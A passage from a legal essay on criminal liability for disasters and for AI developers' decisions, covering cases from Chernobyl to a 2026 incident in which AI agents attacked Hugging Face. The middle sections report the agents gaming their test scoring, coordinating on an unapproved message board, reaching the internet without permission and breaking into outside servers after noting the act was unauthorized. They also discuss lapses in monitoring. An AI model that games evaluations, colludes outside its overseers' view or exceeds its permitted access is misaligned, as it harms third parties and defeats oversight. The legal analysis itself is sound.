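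The six men convicted in July 1987 over the Chernobyl disaster were believed to be the first nuclear plant officials anywhere to be held criminally responsible for safety failures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *6 Guilty in Chernobyl Blast, Sentenced to Labor Camps*. Reactor No. 4 had exploded during an experiment on 26 April 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *6 Go on Trial in Chernobyl Disaster* reported that prosecutors charged five of the plant's staff under an article of the Ukrainian criminal code about safety rules at "explosion-prone plants", and a sixth with negligence. The court sentenced the former director, Viktor Bryukhanov, the chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, and Fomin's deputy, Anatoly Dyatlov, to ten years in labour camps. Three less senior men received between two and five years.

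The three senior men accepted professional responsibility but denied that they were criminals. Fomin told the court, with some justification, that flaws in the reactor's design were the main cause. History Hit's *The Man Blamed for Chernobyl* recounts that Bryukhanov found a letter among the investigators' papers from an expert at the Kurchatov Institute about dangerous design faults, which the authorities had kept secret from Bryukhanov and his staff for 16 years.

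Some of the plant's staff may well have broken important rules. Dyatlov was also accused of sending four workers to check the ruined reactor without protective clothing or any warning, and all four died of radiation poisoning. But it is easier to convict someone who breaks a rule than someone who designs a dangerous machine and conceals its faults, and all six defendants had worked at the plant. Time's *Judgment at Chernobyl* called convictions almost certain in the "tightly controlled" Soviet legal system, so the fact that these convictions lasted is very little evidence of whether they were sound.

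### Lies and missing reports

A lie about a danger can help prosecutors with their hardest problem, proving that the defendant knew about it, because people who lie about a test result usually know what the result was. The best example is Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America. Salmonella from the company's products made more than 700 people ill (Food Safety News, *Six years of appeals ends with the Parnell brothers*, 2025) and killed nine.

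National Geographic published emails from the indictment. When Parnell learned in March 2007 that a shipment would be late because salmonella results had not come back, he replied, "just ship it". But he told a customer whose own tests had found salmonella that he was "dumbfounded" and had never seen such a thing in more than 26 years in the business.

In 2014 a jury convicted Stewart Parnell and his brother Michael, a food broker, of fraud, conspiracy and fraudulently selling misbranded food. It also convicted Stewart of obstructing justice (Thomas, 2018, *Historic Food Poisoning Prison Sentences Will Stand*). Stewart received 28 years in prison and Michael 20. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the judge found at sentencing that their conduct had caused the victims' illnesses. The deaths and illnesses therefore mattered even though the main charges were about deceit.

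An appeal court upheld the sentences in 2018 and called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming". The brothers lost another appeal in August 2025. It concerned their lawyers' failure to ask to move the trial, according to Food Processing's *Parnell Brothers Lose Appeal of Peanut Corporation Salmonella Convictions* (2025).

The DeCosters, who were not accused of knowing that their eggs were contaminated, received three months each. The gap between three months and 28 years indicates how much knowledge and deceit can add to a sentence. Blankenship's one-year sentence is consistent with this, since the jury convicted him only of a misdemeanour safety offence, even though 29 miners had died.

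The trial of Mark Forkner shows that a case about deception can fail. Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 Max, dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over how much training pilots would need. The aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which later played a role in two crashes that killed 346 people. Prosecutors alleged that Forkner had misled the FAA about the software to spare Boeing the cost of extra training.

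The case against Forkner depended on whether he knew that Boeing had changed MCAS in March 2016. According to Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), a presentation by his defence lawyers, the government argued that he knew and should have told the FAA, while Forkner maintained that he did not know. AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* reports that jurors apparently accepted his claim that Boeing's engineers never told him. They took less than two hours to acquit him of four counts of wire fraud on 23 March 2022. Two other counts had already been dismissed.

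Flying's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case* reports that one juror described the affair as more of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". Forkner, the acquitted pilot, was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges, and his lawyers called him a scapegoat. The company had agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement.

This is the problem of many hands again. The engineers who changed the software knew about the change, but Forkner spoke to the regulator. An AI company could easily divide the work the same way, with one team running evaluations and another reporting the results to the government. If the first team doesn't tell the second about an alarming result, the report may be false without anyone having lied.

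A duty to report a hazard would place responsibility on the people who know about it, and American prosecutors are now using one against a ship's engineer. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power twice within four minutes and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six construction workers. In June 2026 prosecutors charged the ship's chief engineer, Karthikeyan Deenadayalan, with wilfully failing to notify the Coast Guard of an unsuitable fuel pump, according to the Associated Press' *Cargo ship's chief engineer charged in 2024 Francis Scott Key bridge collapse* (2026). Prosecutors also filed notice of a deal under which they may eventually drop the charge.

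Prosecutors had already charged the ship's operator and its former technical superintendent, Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair, with offences that included misconduct causing death, failing to report the hazard and making false statements. Their trial is due in October 2027. The charge against Deenadayalan is similar to the one that Judge Kusano wished prosecutors had brought against TEPCO's executives. Prosecutors must prove that the engineer knew about the hazard and deliberately failed to report it, but not that he foresaw that a bridge might collapse.

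### The *Titan* submersible and Uber's self-driving car

Two of the cases are the closest to AI because they involve machines that were new when they killed people. Stockton Rush was the chief executive of OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. On 18 June 2023 the hull gave way below 3,300 metres, killing all five people on board, including Rush, who was the pilot.

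The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concluded that the *Titan* submersible disaster was preventable. OceanGate had never analysed how many dives the hull could survive. It relied heavily on sensors to warn of damage but failed to examine their data properly, and it kept using the *Titan* after incidents that had weakened the hull. Senior staff who raised safety concerns risked losing their jobs.

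There was plenty of evidence that Rush had been told about the dangers. A Coast Guard Reserve officer whom OceanGate had hired also told him in 2017 that his plan was illegal, according to The Journal's *Titan submersible disaster CEO could have been charged criminally if he survived*. OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists" to get around the rules on small passenger vessels. Rush also exaggerated the safety margins and the number of test dives.

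The investigators found that Rush had "exhibited negligence" that contributed to the other four deaths. ABC News' *Titan submersible disaster caused by design flaws, company failures* (2026) reports that they would have recommended manslaughter charges if he had survived. This finding is not a court verdict, and Rush was not alive to answer it.

Stockton Rush's lawyers would have had one very good argument against a charge of recklessness, which is that he got into the submersible himself. Someone who thought the hull was likely to fail would probably have stayed on the ship, although people do sometimes take enormous risks with their own lives. AI executives could make a similar argument about the gravest dangers, since a global catastrophe would also harm them and their families. It may help show that they did not believe a disaster was likely. But sharing a risk does not give anyone permission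 to impose it on others, and the argument would not help against a charge of negligence.

Prosecutors in the Uber case had a living defendant, but they could focus on either a driver's conduct, which was a familiar kind of failing, or the design of an automated system, which was not. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but failed to identify that she was moving into the car's path, Fox News reported. According to Meyer (2019), federal investigators found that automatic braking had been disabled to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", so only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could stop the car.

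Uber chose to disable the brakes and rely on a person who had nothing to do for most of the journey, which was possibly a bad decision about a new technology. The county attorney who reviewed the case found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (Polk, 2019). Her letter gives no reasons and doesn't mention any individual engineer or manager, so we can't tell whether she thought that the decision was reasonable, that it didn't cause the death, or that she couldn't prove a crime. The letter sets no precedent for other companies.

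Another office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's messaging app for employees while a television show played on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board had found that the main cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

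*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. The question is also a fair one for AI companies, especially when an on-call engineer has 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. Prosecutors and jurors can understand a driver looking away from the road more easily than a company's decision about when software should be allowed to brake.

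### Cases that cut against the hypothesis

De Bernardinis's case is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Italy's highest court upheld his conviction for careless reassurance about an uncertain danger, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he had lied. Counting his comments as false statements would make the case fit the hypothesis, but the same standard would cover much of what executives say about safety and erase the distinction between lying and misjudging a risk.

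Vasquez is a weaker exception. Endangerment is a general offence, and her conviction did not require a lie or the breach of a technical rule. However, she pleaded guilty, so no appeal court tested the case, and the danger of not watching the road is familiar. The danger was also familiar in the case of Nathan Hall, the skier, whom a jury convicted under a general standard of negligence. These two cases suggest that prosecutors can win convictions without a specific rule when the jury already understands the danger. They seem to have trouble when they must apply a general standard to an unfamiliar risk.

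Basing a case on deception or detailed safety rules does not guarantee a conviction either. A jury acquitted Forkner in a case about deception, the jury that convicted Blankenship rejected the false-statement charges, and detailed safety rules did not produce a conviction in Harran's case. In each case, prosecutors had to prove the defendant's state of mind as well as the breach or falsehood.

These cases were picked for being famous, so they cannot prove a general rule. Most became famous because people died, and only the Uber decision is an example of prosecutors examining a case and declining to charge. Prosecutors also choose charges they expect to win. If they rarely charge anyone with misjudging a new risk, there will be few convictions for it, whatever juries would have decided.

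L'Aquila and the TEPCO trial are the only cases here in which courts finally decided whether misjudging an uncertain danger was a crime. The two cases had ten defendants, and one conviction stood. But both were about earthquakes, and professional judges in Italy and Japan decided them, so they are a poor guide to how an American or British jury would judge an AI company. A better test would compare the results for different kinds of charge across all serious accidents involving new technology over several decades, including those that led to no charges.

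If Rush had lived, his trial might have been more informative than any of these, because an American jury would have heard about a new machine and years of ignored warnings. But prosecutors might well have also charged him over his false safety claims, and a conviction on those charges alone would not have settled whether ignoring the warnings was a crime.

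## Whether existing crimes cover decisions to train, test and release AI

Nobody has yet stood trial for a decision about a frontier model, but the break-in at Hugging Face provides real facts for testing whether existing offences apply. Slabe thinks none of them squarely fits. That seems right for this incident, because American hacking law punishes people who intend to break into someone else's computer, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to. The answer might be different if staff had known more, or if someone had died.

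### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models, working as agents that choose their own steps, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's accompanying technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

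No human told the agents to carry out the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason they gave was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

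A prosecutor would be more interested in what people at OpenAI knew beforehand.

| Date (2026) | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents using the internet when they were not allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
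| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took it offline and began repairs |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, connected it with the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July, and disclosed its own role |

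The team in May and the responders in June knew about the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July incident did not know about it and did not realise how significant the messages between agents were. If that is correct, this is an example of the problem of many hands at a real AI company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

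OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In July the company was already monitoring many of its training runs this way, but not these tests. That looks careless, but to prove recklessness a prosecutor would need evidence that someone saw the danger and left the tests unmonitored anyway.

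### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The obvious charge is hacking. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), protects computers connected to the internet. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014) describes it as filling gaps left by other federal crimes. Four of the offences in the govinfo text of the Act might apply.

| Offence | What the defendant must have intended | Maximum sentence for a first offence |
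|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2)(C) | Access without authorisation | One year, or five in more serious cases, such as hacking for commercial advantage |
| Damage by sending code, (a)(5)(A) | The damage | Ten years if it causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of $5,000; life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes death |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Access without authorisation | Five years if it causes one of the same harms |
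| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Access without authorisation | One year |

The reckless damage offence does not cover reckless testing, because recklessness is enough only for the damage and the access must be intentional. The offence covers a hacker who enters a hospital's network to look around and carelessly crashes it, but not an engineer who carelessly lets out a model that then enters the network. The engineers who started OpenAI's tests intended the models to attack practice targets, and nothing made public suggests that they intended an attack on Hugging Face.

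Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, describe a company that told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disabled its safeguards, and left it with a restricted connection to the outside world. They suggest prosecutors might argue that this amounted to reckless disregard of a known risk. Even if it did, prosecutors would still have to prove intentional access. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

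They find support in *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. It crashed many of them, though he had not meant it to. An appeal court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove that he intended to gain access without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage.

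Like an AI developer, Morris did not choose each computer his program entered and could not control the program after releasing it. But he designed it to enter computers he had no right to use, so he intended the break-ins and only the damage was accidental, whereas at OpenAI the break-in itself was accidental. Ballard Spahr's other precedent, a civil claim that a Porsche software update had damaged customers' cars, has the same limitation, because Porsche intended the update to reach those cars.

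The prosecution would have a better argument if staff had restarted the tests knowing that agents were already breaking into other companies' systems. A person who goes ahead when practically certain of the result arguably intends it, and the Act does not define "intentionally". But a court might reject this argument, because in 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in part of the Act so that prosecutors would concentrate on people who clearly meant to enter.

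The public facts don't meet that standard anyway. By the time the tests resumed on 7 July, staff had seen agents take over one of OpenAI's own services and reach the internet without permission. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents doing other work in May had used Hugging Face users' credentials left exposed online. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone at OpenAI noticed the use of these credentials at the time and understood that it would probably happen again.

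Proving damage could be difficult too. The Act defines it as an impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or systems, and copying a file does not obviously impair either. Hugging Face's investigation and cleanup costs would count as "loss", but that is a separate requirement. The Act also excludes negligent software design from the civil claims it allows. That exclusion does not apply to prosecutions, but OpenAI's lawyers could cite it as a sign that Congress did not intend the law to cover careless engineering.

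President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the break-in. According to Cohen and colleagues, it tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". But an executive order cannot remove an element of the offence. Its wording is also a better fit for a criminal who uses AI to hack than for a company whose model hacks someone unprompted.

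British law has a similar gap. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm to computers should be a crime. Sections 3 and 3ZA of the Act do cover some reckless harm, and they apply to someone who causes an act as well as to someone who does it. But the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised, and an executive who never expected the model to get outside the company's systems does not know that.

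### Whether a model can be an innocent agent

If no person intended the access, a prosecutor might try to rely on the model's purpose. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued it. If an employee had written that, it would be excellent evidence of intent. But a model is not a legal person, so no court can convict it, and no established rule attributes its purposes to the engineer who started it. A company can sometimes be guilty because of its employees' intent, but a model is not an employee, and that rule would not make any individual guilty.

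The nearest doctrine is innocent agency. Suppose someone poisons a patient's medicine and hands it to an unsuspecting nurse, who gives it to the patient. The poisoner is guilty of murder, just as if they had given the medicine themselves, and the nurse is an innocent agent. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s version of this rule, a person is guilty of an offence if they have the state of mind it requires and cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to commit it.

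A model fits this description badly because it is not a person and, unlike the nurse, who knows nothing about the poison, it is not clearly innocent. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that they were attacking an outside company and continued, while others refused to take part. Even if a court overlooked both problems, it would still need a defendant who intended the crime, as the poisoner did. Federal law avoids the first problem by punishing anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves, but it too requires intention.

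Someone who orders a model to break into a bank can still be prosecuted, because that person intends the break-in and uses the model as a tool, as Morris used his program. The gap in the law exists only when the model chooses the target.

### Causation and intervening acts

Manslaughter does not require intention, so the gap in hacking law matters much less if someone dies. In the earlier example, a vice-president approved internal deployment of a model that had failed an evaluation, and the model then attacked a hospital's computers and killed a patient. The prosecution would have to prove that the vice-president was reckless or grossly negligent and that the approval caused the death.

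Causation requires that the patient would have lived without the approval, and that the connection between the approval and the death is close enough for it to be fair to hold the vice-president responsible. Under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessness requires that the death was within the risk the defendant was aware of, or was a similar harm that was not too remote or accidental. It does not matter if the person harmed was not the one the defendant had in mind. A vice-president who knew that the model might attack vital computers could not avoid liability by saying that they had been thinking of a power station.

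Another person's free and informed choice usually breaks the causal link between a defendant's act and the harm. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), Simon Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man had freely chosen to inject. American courts are often more willing to find causation despite such a choice if it was foreseeable.

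Courts treat animals differently from competent adults. A jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed her neighbour, even though the dogs decided to attack. A model that escapes on its own is closer to the dogs than to the man with the syringe. The law respects the man's choice partly because he can be held responsible for it, and a model can't.

The defence could still argue that the model did something so strange that nobody could have foreseen it, but that argument has been weaker since July 2026. Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation in OpenAI's position to find it harder to plead ignorance, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Prosecutors could quote that phrase at the trial of any executive who later ignored a similar warning.

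### The Florida State University shooting

The only criminal investigation of a frontier developer announced so far concerns a crime that a person, rather than a model, chose to commit. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The man accused, Phoenix Ikner, had allegedly asked ChatGPT what type of gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy. On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. According to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), he said that if a person had given those answers, his prosecutors would be charging that person with murder. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available elsewhere and had not encouraged anything illegal.

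The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the legal theory. Under Florida law, someone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. But an accomplice must intend to help. ChatGPT has no intent that a court would recognise, and nobody has suggested that an OpenAI employee was reading the conversation and wanted the shooting to happen.

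A manslaughter charge would not require proof of intent, but causation would be hard to prove. If a web search would have turned up the same information, the shooting might well have happened without ChatGPT. Ikner, if guilty, also made his own decision to fire.

Prosecutors can sometimes overcome that second obstacle. In 2021 a fifteen-year-old, Ethan Crumbley, killed four students at his Michigan school with a pistol his father had bought for him. That morning staff had shown his parents a disturbing drawing he had made of a gun, and they left him at school. A Michigan appeal court let the case against them go to trial because a jury could find that the shooting was reasonably foreseeable. In 2024 juries convicted both parents of involuntary manslaughter.

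But the Crumbleys had warnings about their son, while a typical ChatGPT engineer knows only that a few of its hundreds of millions of users are dangerous. A closer case is a February 2026 attack in British Columbia in which eight people died. OpenAI had banned the alleged attacker's account months earlier. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by NPR, the account's posts alarmed OpenAI staff enough that they considered telling the police, but the company decided not to. If that is right, identifiable people had a specific warning. But they only failed to act, and a company does not owe the public the legal duties that parents owe a child.

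Uthmeier has not ruled out charging individuals. He said he would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and he subpoenaed organisation charts and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. He also told reporters he was considering criminal liability for the company, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

Rohrer's *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (2026) reported that Florida's investigation was still under way on 8 September. By early December, the state had announced no charges and had not publicly named any individual as a target. Its separate civil lawsuit does name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and seeks to hold him personally liable under consumer-protection law, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

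### Four decisions

Few jurisdictions have a specific "AI development" offence, so prosecutors would usually have to apply ordinary crimes to particular decisions. The table is based on a jurisdiction with a general endangerment offence like the *Model Penal Code*'s and a hacking law like the US federal one.

| Decision | Reckless endangerment | Manslaughter, if someone dies | Computer crime |
|---|---|---|---|
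| Starting a training run | Weak without a warning about this run | Weak, unless the model escapes during training | Very weak, because nobody intends a break-in |
| Testing with safeguards reduced | Possible if staff know the containment is poor and lives are at risk | Possible on the same facts | Weak, unless staff know that agents are already entering other people's systems |
| Internal deployment after a bad evaluation | Strong if the evaluation revealed a danger to life | Strong if that danger caused the death | Weak, for the same reason as testing |
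| Public release | Possible if the safeguards are flimsy | Weak if a user kills deliberately, stronger if the model acts alone | Weak, unless the developer means to help hackers |

Starting a training run is hard to prosecute because nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. But training can still be dangerous. OpenAI's agents first learned to leave each other messages and reach the internet during training in May, weeks before the tests that led to the break-in. A manager who had seen this and started a similar run in the same environment would be in a much worse legal position than one who knew only that AI in general might be dangerous.

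Testing with reduced safeguards is the easiest of the four to defend. A developer needs to see what a model can do without its safeguards to know how strong they must be. After the incident, OpenAI found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during such tests, but those protections would also have hidden some of what the company was trying to measure.

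But the excuse covers only risks necessary for the test. Measuring a model's hacking ability may require switching off its refusals, but not an internet connection that agents can misuse or an unmonitored test environment. A prosecutor should therefore ask whether the defendant knew of a weakness in the containment, how long it would have taken to fix, and what losses the delay would have caused.

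The case for applying existing crimes is strongest when a company deploys a model internally after a bad evaluation. The warning concerns a finished model and a known danger, one person usually approves the deployment, and waiting is an obvious alternative. If the model then acts without direction, no user's choice comes between the approval and the harm. Even so, the evaluation must have revealed a danger to people. A test showing that the model can steal files would support a charge of endangering life only if the defendant also knew that the model might reach systems like a hospital's.

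Where the company is based also matters. California has no general endangerment offence, so a prosecutor there could not charge the vice-president with one if the patient survived. If the patient died, the prosecutor could charge involuntary manslaughter, for which criminal negligence is enough. The same approval could therefore be a felony or no crime, depending on whether a hospital had a backup system.

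If a publicly released model acts on its own, the analysis is much the same as for internal deployment. If a user deliberately kills someone with the model's help, the developer has the defence that Kennedy had, although in America that defence may be weaker if the killing was foreseeable. Reckless endangerment is a more promising charge in that case, because the user's later choice does not undo the danger. The prosecutor would still have to show that the model added something to what the user could easily have found or done without it.

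On these tests, the July break-in falls outside all three kinds of crime. No one died, which rules out manslaughter, and no public evidence shows that the intrusion put anyone in danger of serious injury, which rules out endangerment. The hacking law doesn't apply because it requires intent, which was absent. If the same agents had broken into a hospital's systems and someone had died as a result, a manslaughter charge might have been realistic, provided the developer's staff had known that this could happen.

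### What investigators would still need

Even if someone had died, the public record would not be enough to convict anyone. OpenAI's blog post refers to "an internal team" that saw the early signs and to "leaders" who did not know about them, but names no one. A prosecutor would need to know what that team wrote down in late May and who received it, what the on-call staff understood on 27 June, and who approved the restart on 7 July. Minutes showing that someone objected to the restart would be especially useful.

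The independent investigation does not fill these gaps. METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. Greenblatt says the effectiveness of the safeguards was out of scope, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 to 13 July, after the early warnings. That scope is reasonable for research into why models misbehave, but the investigation cannot establish what any manager knew. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also points out what OpenAI had not disclosed.

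Companies may keep better records in future because their lawyers advise it. The law firm Ballard Spahr tells clients to document each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks considered and the people who approved it, as a defence against a charge of recklessness. If the risk assessment turned out to be a sham, prosecutors could use the same document to identify whom to charge.

Official inquiries could produce some of the missing evidence. As of early December 2026, the only announced inquiry known to be criminal is the one into the Florida shooting.

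| Authority | Subject | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution | ChatGPT and the university shooting | Criminal investigation |
| Florida's attorney general | Harm from ChatGPT | Civil lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman |
| California | The Hugging Face break-in | Civil lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Alabama's attorney general | The Hugging Face break-in | Civil investigation |
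| Delaware's Department of Justice | The Hugging Face break-in | Investigation, civil or criminal status unclear |
| A US Senate subcommittee | OpenAI's handling of the break-in | Legislative inquiry |

California's lawsuit may matter most for the question of what OpenAI's staff knew. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that the lawsuit appears to single it out. If the state proves its allegations, anyone at the company will find it much harder to say that the July attack came as a complete surprise. Proving the incidents would still not show which of them a particular manager had heard about.

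The other inquiries have different aims. In August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The coalition suspects violations of state and federal law, including consumer-protection and privacy statutes (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

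The Delaware Department of Justice, which handles both civil and criminal cases, has issued another subpoena, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman about the Senate inquiry, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An AI safety group has also brought a private suit against OpenAI (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The suit asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls it meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

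The federal government, which enforces the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has not announced a criminal investigation of the break-in. The FBI declined to comment in July, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Federal investigations often begin in secret, so one may exist. The Act would be a poor basis for charging anyone unless investigators found someone who intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers, or was practically certain that they would.

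## Crimes written or proposed for AI developers

Legislators can close gaps like the one in hacking law by writing crimes specifically for people who build AI. Several have tried since 2024, but most of the drafts have stalled or lost their criminal penalties. The drafts differ widely in what a prosecutor would have to prove.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Who could be convicted | Longest prison term | Progress |
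|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, US | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a superintelligent system, or one with a listed warning trait | Recklessness is enough | Any person, and companies | 20 years | Introduced in September 2026, not passed |
| Tennessee SB 1493, as introduced | Training AI to encourage suicide, act as a companion or do other listed things | Knowledge | Any person | 60 years | Enacted as a study, without the felony |
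| Italy, Law 132 of 2025 | Omitting safety measures for AI and so creating a concrete danger | Intention or negligence | Individuals, with separate rules for companies | Left to a later decree | Enabling law in force since October 2025; article 437-bis drafted |
| California SB 1047, original version | Falsely certifying compliance to a state agency | Knowledge that the statement is false | The senior officer who signs | Four years | Clause removed, then bill vetoed, in 2024 |
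| Britain, Crime and Policing Bill | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made to produce child abuse images | The tool's purpose is part of the definition | Any person | Five years | Put to Parliament in 2025 |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the broadest of these proposals on 3 September 2026. They cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They introduced the bill on 23 September. A British bill has the same aim, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

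The permanent part of the American bill bans superintelligence, defined as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

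The temporary part would stop work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

A person who broke these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the penalties also cover attempts, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, likens the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, because federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for making a nuclear weapon without authority and requires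 that the person do it knowingly. Someone who makes a nuclear weapon knows what they are making, but an AI developer may discover what a model can do only after training it.

Sanders's office also presents the bill as holding AI companies to their own promises. OpenAI, for instance, had said it would "halt further development" if its technology outgrew the company's ability to operate safely. But the ban on superintelligence would apply even to a company with adequate safeguards, whereas OpenAI had promised to halt only if it lacked them.

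The sponsors' summary does not mention a state of mind, but Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. On the natural reading of the bill, this is a lower bar than reckless manslaughter, which requires awareness of a risk of death. The executive with the memo need only have been aware of a substantial risk that the model would have a banned trait.

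One of the six listed traits is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and the memo warned of that ability. The executive could therefore be guilty even if the test environment was perfectly secure. The engineer who started the run could be guilty too, because the ban applies to anyone who develops such a system. It also applies to anyone who funds one, so an investor who had seen the memo might also risk prosecution.

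Some people who could face prison under the bill support it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

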